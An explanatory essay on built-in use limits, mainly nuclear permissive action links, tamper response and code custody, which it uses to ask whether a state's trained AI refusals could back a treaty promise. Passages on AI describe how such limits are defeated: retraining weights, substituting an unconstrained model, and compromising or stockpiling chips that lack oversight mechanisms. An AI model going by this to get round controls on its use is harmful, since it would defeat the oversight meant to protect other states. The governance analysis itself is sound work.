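# Built-in limits on weapons, dual-use devices and AI models: how they work and which have held

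## What a built-in limit consists of and whom it must stop

A built-in limit is a restriction on use that engineers place inside a device, its software or an AI model, rather than a rule people must remember and obey. Most American nuclear weapons have coded locks that block arming. Some consumer drones have carried maps that kept them away from airports, and AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests. In each case, someone who has the device or model may want to remove the limit.

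Writers on AI and international law have begun to ask whether such a limit could back a promise between states. A state that leads in AI could pledge not to use it against others, and could train its models to refuse such tasks. The essay *Law-Following AI 3* describes a bargain this might support, in which some states forgo military AI in return for security assurances from the states that develop it. With fewer programmes, there would be fewer chances of a catastrophic accident. The essay also notes, in a footnote, that Ukraine gave up its post-Soviet nuclear arsenal for assurances that Russia later violated. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the assurance into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents would follow their state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty.

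Suppose State A trains its military AI to refuse attacks on State B, and tells State B so. Would the refusal hold if State A's government later wanted to remove it? No states have tried this, but older limits have a long record. American laboratories began work on locks for nuclear weapons in about 1961, and owners, thieves and competitors have been testing other kinds of limits for decades.

### Four parts

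Every built-in limit has four parts: something it senses, a rule, something it blocks, and someone who can change the rule. A speed limiter on a hire company's van, for example, senses how fast the wheels turn. Its rule might be a maximum of 100 kilometres an hour, and it blocks the extra fuel that would take the van past that speed. The company's mechanic has a password for the engine software and can change the maximum. The driver is the holder, the person with the device in hand, and the mechanic is the keyholder, the person who can lift or change the limit.

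An article on nuclear command in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, distinguishes authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. A speed-limit sign is an ordinary rule because it removes a driver's authority to go faster but not the ability. The same distinction applies to nuclear codes. An authentication code proves that the person giving an order is entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the weapon, so only the enabling code is part of a built-in limit.

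Rules without a limit behind them can fail even when nobody intends harm. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, after a series of people skipped checks or did them poorly. People who know that others will check tend to slack off, so adding checkers helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of five people checking in turn, each of whom misses an error one time in ten. If they failed independently, all five would miss it only one time in 100,000.

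What a limit can do depends largely on what it can detect. Designers of nuclear weapons looked for an environmental condition that occurs only in proper use. A missile warhead had to pass through zero gravity before it would arm, and an artillery shell had to undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Atomic demolition charges offered no such condition, as Anderson notes, because soldiers carry the charge to its target and set a timer, and a thief would do the same. State A's model is closer to the demolition charge than to the shell, because it has only the text and data that its users supply, and they choose whether to mention that the target is in State B.

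A rule can be as simple as a comparison of two numbers. The American rule for warheads, "authorization, environment, intent", is more complex. It requires that the president or a lawful successor has authorised the use, that the weapon has sensed the right surroundings, and that the officer in command unambiguously orders it. An engineer can write down either rule and check the device against it. A trained restriction, which is a model's learned tendency to refuse, contains no written rule to inspect because it is spread through the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that make up the model.

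In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) drew a lesson for computer security from the public record on nuclear locks, which is that a lock should block the one path that every use must take. The van's fuel supply is such a path, but a buzzer that sounds at 100 can be disconnected without affecting how the van runs. Bellovin adds that the vital secret should not be stored inside the lock, where someone could take the device apart and read it.

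A key can be split among several people. The cryptographers Blakley and Shamir independently found a way to do this in 1979, which Anderson explains with geometry. The unlock code is a point C on an axis, and each cabinet minister holds one point on a random line through C. One minister alone cannot find C, because a line through a single point could meet the axis anywhere, but two ministers can draw the line and find it. The line lies in a random plane, and each general holds one point on that plane. Three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane and find where it cuts the axis, but two generals alone cannot. In principle, two states could split the key to a device this way so that neither could unlock it without the other.

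### Picking, bypassing and substituting

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in a 1987 book on the control of nuclear weapons that the two ways to foil any lock, whether on a car's ignition or a bomb, are to pick it and to bypass it. Picking means getting the key by guessing, theft or bribery. A van driver who learns the mechanic's password has picked the speed limiter. Bypassing means defeating the lock without the key, for instance by wiring around the limiter or feeding it a false wheel speed.

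Guessing a code and bypassing the lock call for different defences. American weapon codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve, which raised the number of possible codes from ten thousand to a trillion. Longer codes are much harder to guess, but they don't stop someone from bypassing the lock with a wire. Stein and Feaver thought bypassing was the harder problem, and designers addressed it with tamper response, which disables a device when someone interferes with it.

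A holder can also substitute, which means leaving the lock intact and using another device that has none. Substituting is little use to a thief who has one stolen bomb and no prospect of another, but the van driver can hire from a different company. For AI chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a scheme that would build oversight into the chips. Its list of threats includes secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the mechanism and stockpiling legal chips that lack it, neither of which better locks would prevent.

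According to the same paper, a cheat would have to compromise a great many chips to break a norm on developing large AI models. Norms on running a finished model or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) are easier to break, because a few compromised chips are enough for some violations, though larger ones take more.

### Accidents and adversaries

Some mechanisms that look like locks guard only against accidents. Bellovin describes a component in nuclear weapons that responds only to a particular 24-bit signal and locks up if a single bit is wrong. Stray electricity that produced 24 random bits would have about one chance in 16.8 million (2<sup>24</sup>) of matching the signal. Accidents can also produce regular patterns, so the designers chose a signal that no conceivable accident was likely to generate.

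The signal is not classified and does not need to be, because a fire could produce it only by chance, at odds of one in 16.8 million. A person who looked it up could reproduce it every time, so the component offers no protection against them. This makes it a safety mechanism rather than a security mechanism, which has to work against someone who studies it, chooses the moment and tries again. A security mechanism's design may be public, on the nineteenth-century principle that security should rest on the key alone, but its key must stay secret.

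The same device can work well as a safety measure but poorly as a security measure. A drone geofence that keeps thousands of inattentive pilots away from runways is an effective safety measure, but this doesn't show that it would stop a pilot who intends to fly there.

### Grades of adversary

It is therefore meaningless to call a limit strong without saying whom it must stop. The least demanding case is the careless user, who is not trying to defeat the limit and may not know it exists. The next is the skilled hobbyist, who fits the class of "clever outsiders" in a scale of attackers that IBM engineers proposed in 1991 and *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reproduces. Clever outsiders are intelligent people with moderately sophisticated equipment and incomplete knowledge of the system, and they tend to exploit existing weaknesses. IBM's middle class, "knowledgeable insiders",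 have specialised training, better tools and potential access to most of the system. The top class, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists. The extreme case is a state with weapons laboratories, which is the attacker that designers of the later American nuclear locks had in mind.

IBM's scale has no separate place for the commercial seller of unlocks, who may be no more skilled than a good hobbyist. The seller matters because a single successful unlock can be sold to every customer, including careless users, even if the limit would otherwise take an expert to remove. Equipment is also more widely available. Anderson's later textbook chapter, also called *Tamper Resistance*, says that clever outsiders now rent the machines of funded organisations, and that university teams and commercial competitors work at a level once associated with national laboratories.

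Proposals for AI have started to specify their adversaries. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, chiefly by a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret billion-dollar project. Its "ambitious" case is a state that has the chips and works on them openly. Such a state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. For theft from AI developers, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use five grades of attacker, each matched to a level of protection. They expect that developers might be unable to reach the top two levels without government help.

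State A belongs in the highest grade on any of these scales.

### Limits on others and limits on oneself

Bellovin lists four groups the nuclear lock was meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies, who were the original reason for it. In each case, the party holding the weapon is different from the party holding the key. This is true even of the troops, because the government can lock its officers out of a weapon and keep its own access.

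Commercial limits have the same structure. Printer makers put chips in toner cartridges to keep rival cartridges out, and the rivals work to defeat the chips. Anderson observes that both sides are acting lawfully, so an "adversary" need not be a criminal. The person using a limited device often owns it and has a legitimate reason to want the limit removed.

State A's promise is different because State A is the maker, holder and keyholder at once. It made the model, holds the weights and can retrain them, so it can remove the limit without having to defeat it. A limit that a party places on itself therefore cannot work the way a lock does. It can still be worth something if State A gives part of the key to someone else, or if removing the limit is slow, expensive or visible to State B.

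*Law-Following AI 3* describes a comparable deal between two rival AI companies that relies mostly on inspection. A neutral third party, bound to confidentiality, would examine each company's advanced agents and how it develops them. The deal would cover every such agent that either company trains, uses, benefits from or deploys, so that neither could give a forbidden task to an agent outside the deal. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same issue when it asks whether a treaty should bind all of a state's agents or only those in certain domains. If State A keeps one capable model outside the promise, it can give that model the forbidden task without altering the trained refusal in the others.

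### Five questions to ask of any limit

Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks keep the modules that check customers' PINs in a supervised computer room, where fairly simple protection is enough. A pay-TV card, by contrast, sits in the subscriber's home, where nobody is watching it.

Who has the key? If the holder has it, the limit depends on the holder's continued willingness to leave it in place.

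A limit is easier to defeat if the holder can practise on copies. Pay-TV pirates can buy as many cards as they like. *Nuclear Command and Control* says that designers of nuclear locks assumed a government that stole a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some of them, and some of its technicians, to get one working. That government would lose a bomb with each failure, while someone trying to defeat the limit on an AI model would lose only a copy of a file.

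It also matters whether a substitute is available now or will be soon, and whether anyone would notice if the limit were defeated. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, separates devices that resist tampering, devices that respond to it and tamper-evident devices, which are built so that interference leaves traces. Weingart points out that the traces are worthless if no one looks for them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nevertheless thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for limits in AI chips, modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, because absolute tamper-proofing is too much to ask. Retraining a model does not break a physical seal, so State B could hope to detect retraining only if it, or an inspector it trusted, could examine the model that State A was actually running.

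## The coded lock inside a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The US Department of Defense (DoD) defines PALs slightly more broadly in its *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*. Under its definition, a PAL can be in or on the weapon, can block launching as well as arming, and may include cables and equipment outside the weapon.

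The PAL's name took a while to settle. Bellovin gives the original as "Prohibited Action Link", while Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, uses "Prescribed Action Links" for 1960 to 1962. Sandia, where Stevens worked for decades, is the American laboratory that engineers much of the weapons' non-nuclear hardware. "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control, which Stevens treats as three disciplines with separate histories. Devices that keep a bomb from going off in a plane crash belong to safety, guards and fences to security, and the PAL to use control.

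### From the connector to the arming circuit

Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued for such a lock in a January 1961 memo. The memo, which includes an appendix describing a prototype, is the clearest public account of the mechanism and one of the earliest. An operator would send a coded signal through an easily reached connector, for example near one of the weapon's access doors. A cable would carry the signal to a decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. A switch in the decoder would keep critical arming circuits disconnected until the right signal arrived, and then complete them. The owners could reset the code.

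*Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002), a history of the American weapons complex published by Sandia, describes a typical PAL in much the same way. A controller on the ground or in an aircraft remotely operates a motor-driven electrical switch inside the weapon. The arming signal cannot pass until the switch closes. Closing the switch does not set off the weapon, which a crew still has to arm and deliver.

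The lock interrupts arming rather than firing partly because this takes far fewer switches. One early bomb, the Mark 5, had 92 detonation points, so a lock there would have needed 92 switches. Locking the arming circuits also keeps the weapon out of the armed state, which is dangerous in itself. Like the van's fuel supply, the arming circuits are needed for every use.

### From combination locks to category F

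The first locks were mechanical combination locks. Some filled the space where a component had to be inserted for the weapon to work, some interrupted an electrical circuit, and others blocked access to the arming controls. Accounts of the code length range from three digits to five. A four-digit version let two people each hold half the combination, so neither could open the lock alone. According to Bellovin, mechanical locks still made up half of all PALs in 1981.

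The later locks are identified by letters. The table below combines the short list in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) with details from other open accounts.

| Category | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| A | One of four digits | An electromechanical switch, which crews operated by plugging in a portable controller |
| B | One of four digits | Control from the cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or set a new code; later versions limited wrong tries |
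| C | One of six digits | A longer code, with limited tries |
| D | Several of six digits | Separate codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| F | Several of twelve digits | A much longer code |

Some details of these categories are uncertain. Some accounts give category A five digits. Category C may have been only a late version of B, and a declassified government list of the categories omits it. None of these lists has a category E. The date of the declassified list is also doubtful. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online archive, dates it to 1975, but the list's title credits the designs to the Department of Energy, which did not exist until October 1977.

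A category D lock accepts several codes. When each weapon had only one, a commander who wanted to release some weapons and not others had to give each group its own code and send the codes separately. With category D locks, a hundred warheads can share one code while fifty of them also share a second. The first code then releases all hundred, and the second releases only the fifty. According to the declassified list, this type of lock has six unlock codes, any one of which allows arming, and engineers first designed it for the warhead of the Lance, a short-range battlefield missile.

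A training code produces a realistic response during an exercise but leaves the weapon locked. Troops about to be overrun can use a disabling code to make the weapon unusable.

### Guessing the code

Public sources do not give the time each try takes or the number of wrong tries a lock allows. If each try took ten seconds and tries were unlimited, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 28 hours, and finding the right one would take half that on average. Trying every six-digit code would take about 116 days, and every twelve-digit code more than 300,000 years.

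A four-digit lock with unlimited tries therefore protects a weapon only if guards are likely to return within a day or so. Limiting the tries adds more protection than an extra digit or two. If the lock allows five tries (again an assumption), a thief has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code, 5 in a million for six digits and 5 in a trillion for twelve.

Accepting several codes makes guessing easier, because a guess can match any of them. With six valid six-digit codes, five tries succeed about 30 times in a million, compared with 5 times in a million when only one code is valid. The chance is still small, but the flexibility of category D made the lock less secure, and the longer codes of category F more than made up for this.

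Longer codes also protect better against insiders. A person who holds half of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try, and a 1 in 20 chance of finding the right one within five tries. Half of a twelve-digit code leaves a million possibilities. Splitting a short code between two officers therefore gives much less protection against either of them than one would expect from a rule that both must be present.

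Locks have differed in what they do after too many wrong codes. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, later category B locks accept no further codes until someone resets them. Bellovin describes recent locks that permanently disable the weapon. With those, a crew that mistypes the code too often under stress would lose a working weapon.

### Bypassing the lock

This arithmetic does not apply to a thief who bypasses the lock, and designers worried about that from the start. They attached the earliest PALs to the weapon's electrical circuitry and recognised that someone could wire around them fairly easily. They first responded by burying the device deep in the weapon, as it already was in Agnew's prototype, so that a thief would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. They also put misleading markings on some locks to hide the part's purpose from anyone without the manual.

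Burying and disguising a lock only delays a thief who has already stolen the weapon and has time to work on it. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory stopped trying to make the lock indestructible and set out to make the weapon fail if anyone interfered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this would work, and the design later went into categories D and F. According to Stein and Feaver's 1987 book, entering too many false codes or trying to get around the lock leaves the weapon permanently inoperative, and it has to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly.

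With tamper response, a thief's first mistake ruins the weapon, whereas a thief can keep trying to open an ordinary lock because failed attempts don't make it any stronger. Only someone who can do the work of the factory that built the weapon can repair the damage, and a state able to do that work has less need to steal a bomb.

The Pentagon distinguishes two kinds of system for disabling a nuclear weapon. An active protection system, as the handbook defines it, senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A command disablement system disables the warhead nonviolently when a person activates it. Neither system is on every American weapon.

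An automatic system can also be triggered while the owner still has the weapon. A false alarm means losing a warhead, and an enemy who found a way to set off the response from outside could disable weapons without capturing them. The protective barrier therefore has to respond to a thief's tampering but not to years of transport, vibration and maintenance.

### Strong links, weak links and the aircraft's own switch

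Popular accounts often confuse the PAL with several other devices that can keep a nuclear weapon from detonating. The most important of these are strong links and weak links, which are meant to prevent accidents.

Engineers enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. A strong link is a rugged mechanical device in that barrier that opens only for one particular pattern of signals. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that is designed to fail early. A common example is a capacitor made of materials that melt at fairly low temperatures. In the handbook's example of a fuel fire, the capacitor fails at 450°F (about 230°C) and the strong link at 1,100°F (about 590°C), so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong link fails.

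Plummer and Greenwood describe the approach this replaced in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*. Engineers in the 1950s kept circuits well apart and calculated how a damaged weapon would behave. In effect, they relied on the damage to make the weapon safe. They assumed, for instance, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuits, and that an electrical fault to ground would make the weapon a dud. Some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and a fault might instead cause further damage that nobody could predict.

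The United States requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a million per credible accident. Analysts credit a single strong link with a failure probability below one in a thousand, so a weapon needs two. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently, so designers give them different signal patterns and usually different mechanisms. Plummer and Greenwood add that the links should also have separate weak links, though lack of space has sometimes prevented this.

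American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. This doesn't prove that the combination of strong links, weak links and the barrier works, because most of the accidents happened before the first weapon to use all three, a version of the B61 bomb that Loeber dates to 1977. Those earlier accidents tested older precautions. One was to keep the nuclear capsule out of the bomb until it was needed. Another was to design the explosives so that setting them off at a single point would give no significant nuclear yield.

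Environmental sensing devices, such as those that detect zero gravity, serve both safety and control, according to the handbook. But an accident can produce conditions similar to those of a delivery. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, as it would have over a target. Plummer and Greenwood conclude that a bomb's sensors cannot easily distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental one, which is why one strong link now requires a signal of human intent that the weapon does not store.

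Bombers also have a coded lock, separate from the PAL in the warhead. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter in a DoD safety manual, calls it the Code Enable System and lists it as a feature of the weapon system. When B-1 bombers stood nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off. The aircrew could then fly towards a target, but could not use the bombs until they received a code by radio to unlock the aircraft's own system. After that, the crew still had to give the intent signal, and the bomb's sensors had to detect that it was falling.

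The B-1 had no cockpit controls for the PALs, apparently to save money, so the aircraft's switch was the only coded barrier after take-off. Because that switch was part of the aircraft, no code would have protected a bomb that someone removed after its PAL had been unlocked.

### Where the codes are

The president carries a card with codes for proving identity, and the briefcase known as the football contains attack messages with authorisation codes. These are separate from the codes that unlock the bombs, which the president does not carry. Bellovin notes that President Carter's card once went to the cleaners, and that the FBI took President Reagan's by accident after he was shot. Losing the card might have delayed an order but could not have armed a weapon.

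The PAL codes are held lower in the chain of command and more widely, but the commander of an individual weapon does not have them. Some air force bases keep encrypted copies, which are among the first things staff must destroy in an emergency. When a valid order arrives, the officer who controls the weapon system orders the crew to enter the code. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule.

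American weapons officials speak of the "always/never" rule: a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never at any other time. This makes it hard to decide how widely to distribute the codes. Donald Cotter, writing in 1987 on peacetime nuclear operations, explained that control suffers if too many places hold the codes, but if too few do, an enemy could destroy those places and leave the surviving forces with weapons that nobody can unlock. Planners gave high priority to surviving an attack, which pushed them towards keeping copies in more places, and so increased the number of places from which a code could leak.

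Slow communications can make it harder to decide where to keep a submarine's weapon codes. According to Bellovin, one radio system for reaching submerged submarines carries about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take some 40 minutes, plus the time needed to prove that the order was genuine. Keeping the codes ashore could therefore leave submarines unable to fire in time, while keeping them aboard would bring the crew much closer to being able to unlock the weapons without authorization.

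A lock can also make forces more ready. With PALs, commanders could move weapons out of vulnerable depots in a crisis with less fear that whoever captured one could use it.

This protection ends when the code is released. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, PALs are a way to keep warheads safe in transit and storage, and the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president authorises any. After a first limited strike, when leaders most need to stop further launches, some weapons may be unlocked and their crews under attack. Crews can relock a weapon that has a category B lock or later, but only if they receive the order and obey it.

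### How good is the evidence?

Stein and Feaver made the strongest claim about PALs, writing that it was "currently believed" in 1987 that even someone with a captured weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory could not detonate the weapon without the code. This applies only to category D and F locks, which have the full protective system, and many American weapons still had older locks in the 1980s. The claim also covers only detonating the weapon as built, and the nuclear material inside would still be dangerous in a thief's hands.

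No public test supports the claim. A fair test would give a skilled team a real weapon, or a faithful copy without the nuclear material, and let them work on it for months. If the laboratories have run such tests, the results are secret. The open literature relies on what officials and weapons designers have chosen to say, such as one designer's comparison of bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Such remarks don't measure how hard a bypass would be, and the people making them have reason to discourage thieves.

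Official descriptions of PALs have been more modest. DoD's 1996 manual describes them as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts from achieving a nuclear detonation. In 1976 an American admiral told Congress only that they reduced the probability of one. Neither statement implies that the locks were unbeatable. They do not contradict Stein and Feaver outright, though, since a manual that covers every type of lock has to allow for the weakest.

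Bellovin, who collected the public record over several years, thought the newest locks probably could not be bypassed, but admitted that he still knew nothing definite about how they worked. Tamper response probably made bypassing much harder than it had been in the early 1960s, though outsiders cannot check how much harder.

There is one piece of indirect evidence that knowing the design of a PAL is not enough to open it. In 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union, which declined it. American officials probably would not have made the offer if it would have let the Soviets open American locks. But the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own and little use for a stolen American bomb, so the offer may show only that the officials considered the risk small.

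## Who had the codes: nuclear locks in NATO, at home and in Ukraine

Outsiders know more about where the United States fitted PALs, and who held the codes, than about how well the locks would resist a thief. In the late 1950s, the United States arranged to station nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. The weapons were to stay in American custody, and only the president, or a commander to whom the president had delegated the power, could order their use.

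Around 1960 a team from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited the bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, to see how custody worked in practice. At one airfield they found an allied aircraft on the runway with working nuclear bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

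The team thought the arrangement inadequate and possibly illegal. The pilot could use those bombs even though the United States had authority over them. Agnew proposed a lock in a January 1961 memo.

### Kennedy's order

In June 1962, President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those for American forces. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described four aims a lock might serve. It might stop a single deranged person from using a weapon, satisfy the legal and political requirement that America control its own weapons, or stop American or allied troops from using them without permission in a crisis or a battle. The most difficult aim was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

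Wiesner told Kennedy that the existing locks could not fully achieve this, because the laboratories were still developing tamper response. So Wiesner began by asking how quickly crews could install the best equipment available.

Most aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock with a number code. For bombs that could not easily take one, Wiesner proposed a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed to work. Troops would keep these plugs, and those for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. The plan had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a small missile that troops might deploy close to the front, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

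The cheapest of five options cost $2.9 million and covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at $23.4 million, which also covered American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected crews to finish the work by August 1964.

The American military long resisted PALs. A locked weapon is useless if the code does not arrive, and even an American task force that wanted the lock developed quickly feared that communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons there before anyone could authorise their use. Wiesner answered that headquarters could, if necessary, give the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons, which would make the weapons as ready as they had been without locks. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that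 a change of policy could undo most of their effect without any change to the hardware.

The military finally accepted the locks because commanders could disperse locked weapons more freely in a crisis, so the locks also benefited the people they restrained.

### Fourteen years to fit the locks

When the Cuban missile crisis began four months after Kennedy's order, some weapons had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Turkey controlled the missiles but not the warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

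The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme that status in March 1963. The work was still unfinished in 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. The American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in battle) still had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of these weapons. Fitting PALs to the remaining weapons took another two years.

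Many of the locks were also crude. In 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks of a kind that Wiesner had proposed in 1962 as a stopgap for bombs. The locks were cheap and development models already existed in 1962, so reluctance and competing priorities probably explain more of the delay than engineering does.

### The eight zeros

Progress was even slower for the long-range missiles and bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which were based mainly in the United States. Their own commanders might misuse them, though no ally could seize them. One general who reported to Thomas Power, who headed SAC, later recalled worrying that Power was "not stable" and could launch the force under certain conditions. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's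 *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said the missiles were in effect unlocked until 1977. Crews in underground control centres had to "enable" a missile before it would accept a launch command, and Blair said every crew knew the code for this, 00000000. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when the House Armed Services Committee asked, the military replied that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

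Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual, the eight code switches on the enabling panel were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. The 1978 manual added one. According to a declassified SAC history, the command had decided to remove the enabling code from the control centres and install panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order.

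These documents make it hard to dispute Blair's main point that, before 1977, crews needed no code from outside to enable their missiles. The military's denial may depend on the narrower question of whether the zeros were a code or just the switches' resting position. According to the National Park Service, Blair was in the Air Force only from 1972 to 1974, so his first-hand testimony covers part of the period and evidence for the rest has to come from the manuals.

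This panel was in a control centre and governed the launch of the missile, not the arming of its warhead. It was therefore not a PAL, though people often tell the story as if it were about a PAL set to zeros. A launch code would not stop a thief who removed the warhead from the missile.

The change in 1977 was partly meant to save money. SAC wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, and it proposed letting one of the two officers sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, so SAC needed a technical barrier to compensate. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

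### Submarines and British bombs

For decades, the US Navy's submarine missiles had no PALs. A submarine at sea is hard to steal from and has no foreign troops aboard, and a code from shore might arrive too late. The navy relied instead on a launch procedure that required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the crew. A rogue captain would have had to win over many people. That was a serious obstacle, but a smaller one if the crew believed the order was genuine. The navy later added a coded control similar to the one on bombers.

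Some other naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, but the navy activated them only when the weapons came ashore.

Britain's air force secured its nuclear bombs with a simple key until the 1990s. Britain's missile submarines can still fire without a code from shore. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and those instructions would be useless if the crew needed a signal from the government to fire.

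### What Ukraine held and what Moscow kept

In all these cases, a government was trying to control its own forces or its allies. Ukraine came closer to testing whether a lock could hold against another state. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Moscow controlled the use of the weapons.

The table draws on Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017), which uses Ukrainian and American archives and interviews, and on Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022). The table gives ranges for the cruise missiles and tactical weapons because counts vary.

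| Weapon | Number in Ukraine | What would have helped Ukraine take control | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 missile | 130, with six warheads each | A Ukrainian industry that built the guidance system | Missiles built elsewhere, toxic fuel, and a service life ending in 1998 |
| SS-24 missile | 46, with ten warheads each | A Ukrainian factory that built the missile | Guidance built in Russia, and a minimum range of 2,700 km, too long for targets in European Russia |
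| Air-launched cruise missile | About 600 to 1,070 | Weak locks, and storage about a mile from the bombers' runways | Flight codes that Russia said it had removed by May 1993 |
| Tactical weapon | About 2,600 to 2,900 | Little time to do anything | Removal to Russia by mid-1992 |

Ukraine also had people who understood the locks. Monolit, a firm in Kharkiv, had made command equipment for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access.

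Soviet engineers had built the missile force as a single system, with underground cables running to Moscow. After the Soviet Union broke up, launch authority rested with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. They were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let the Russian president skip this consultation in an emergency.

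According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, preplanned launch codes remained in the rocket army's underground command centres in Ukraine, although the authority to launch remained in Moscow. It is unclear what someone could have done with those codes alone. The centres' officers were also part of the barrier, and Budjeryn found that the missile forces' top commanders remained under their old Soviet oath until early 1994.

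Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop Russia from firing the missiles, since an enemy might then retaliate against Ukraine. He was less interested in firing them himself. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance, confirmed that nobody could add such a button without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk settled for an exchange of codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the rocket army. Nothing in the equipment enforced this arrangement, so if Moscow had ordered a launch, Ukraine's veto would have depended on Mikhtyuk's willingness to consult Kravchuk first.

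### How long would it have taken?

Published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of launches range from six to 18 months. Sinovets and Budjeryn take this range from two outside analyses written in 1993. *Time* reported that Russian officers estimated that breaking the codes would take six months to a year, but Russia wanted the weapons back and had reason to raise the alarm. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) gives 12 to 18 months for complete operational control, citing unnamed "Western analysts".

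None of these figures comes from a known trial. They also measure different things, since a state that has broken a launch code may still need to retarget the missile and maintain its warheads. Still, several people with different sympathies thought Ukraine could have operated a nuclear arsenal. Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* concludes that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked in a relatively short time. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* cites a future CIA director who believed Ukraine had the means to operate an arsenal. Six to eighteen months is a reasonable guess for launching some of the missiles, but probably too short to build a force Ukraine could have relied on for years.

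Ukraine might have been able to bypass the locks without breaking the codes. Blair, who also studied Soviet nuclear command, thought its easiest route was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24s. Ukraine had the factories and engineers to do this. The cruise missiles did have PALs, but Blair called them "just gimmicks designed to buy time". This is one specialist's opinion of one type of Soviet lock, and it is weak evidence about the best American ones.

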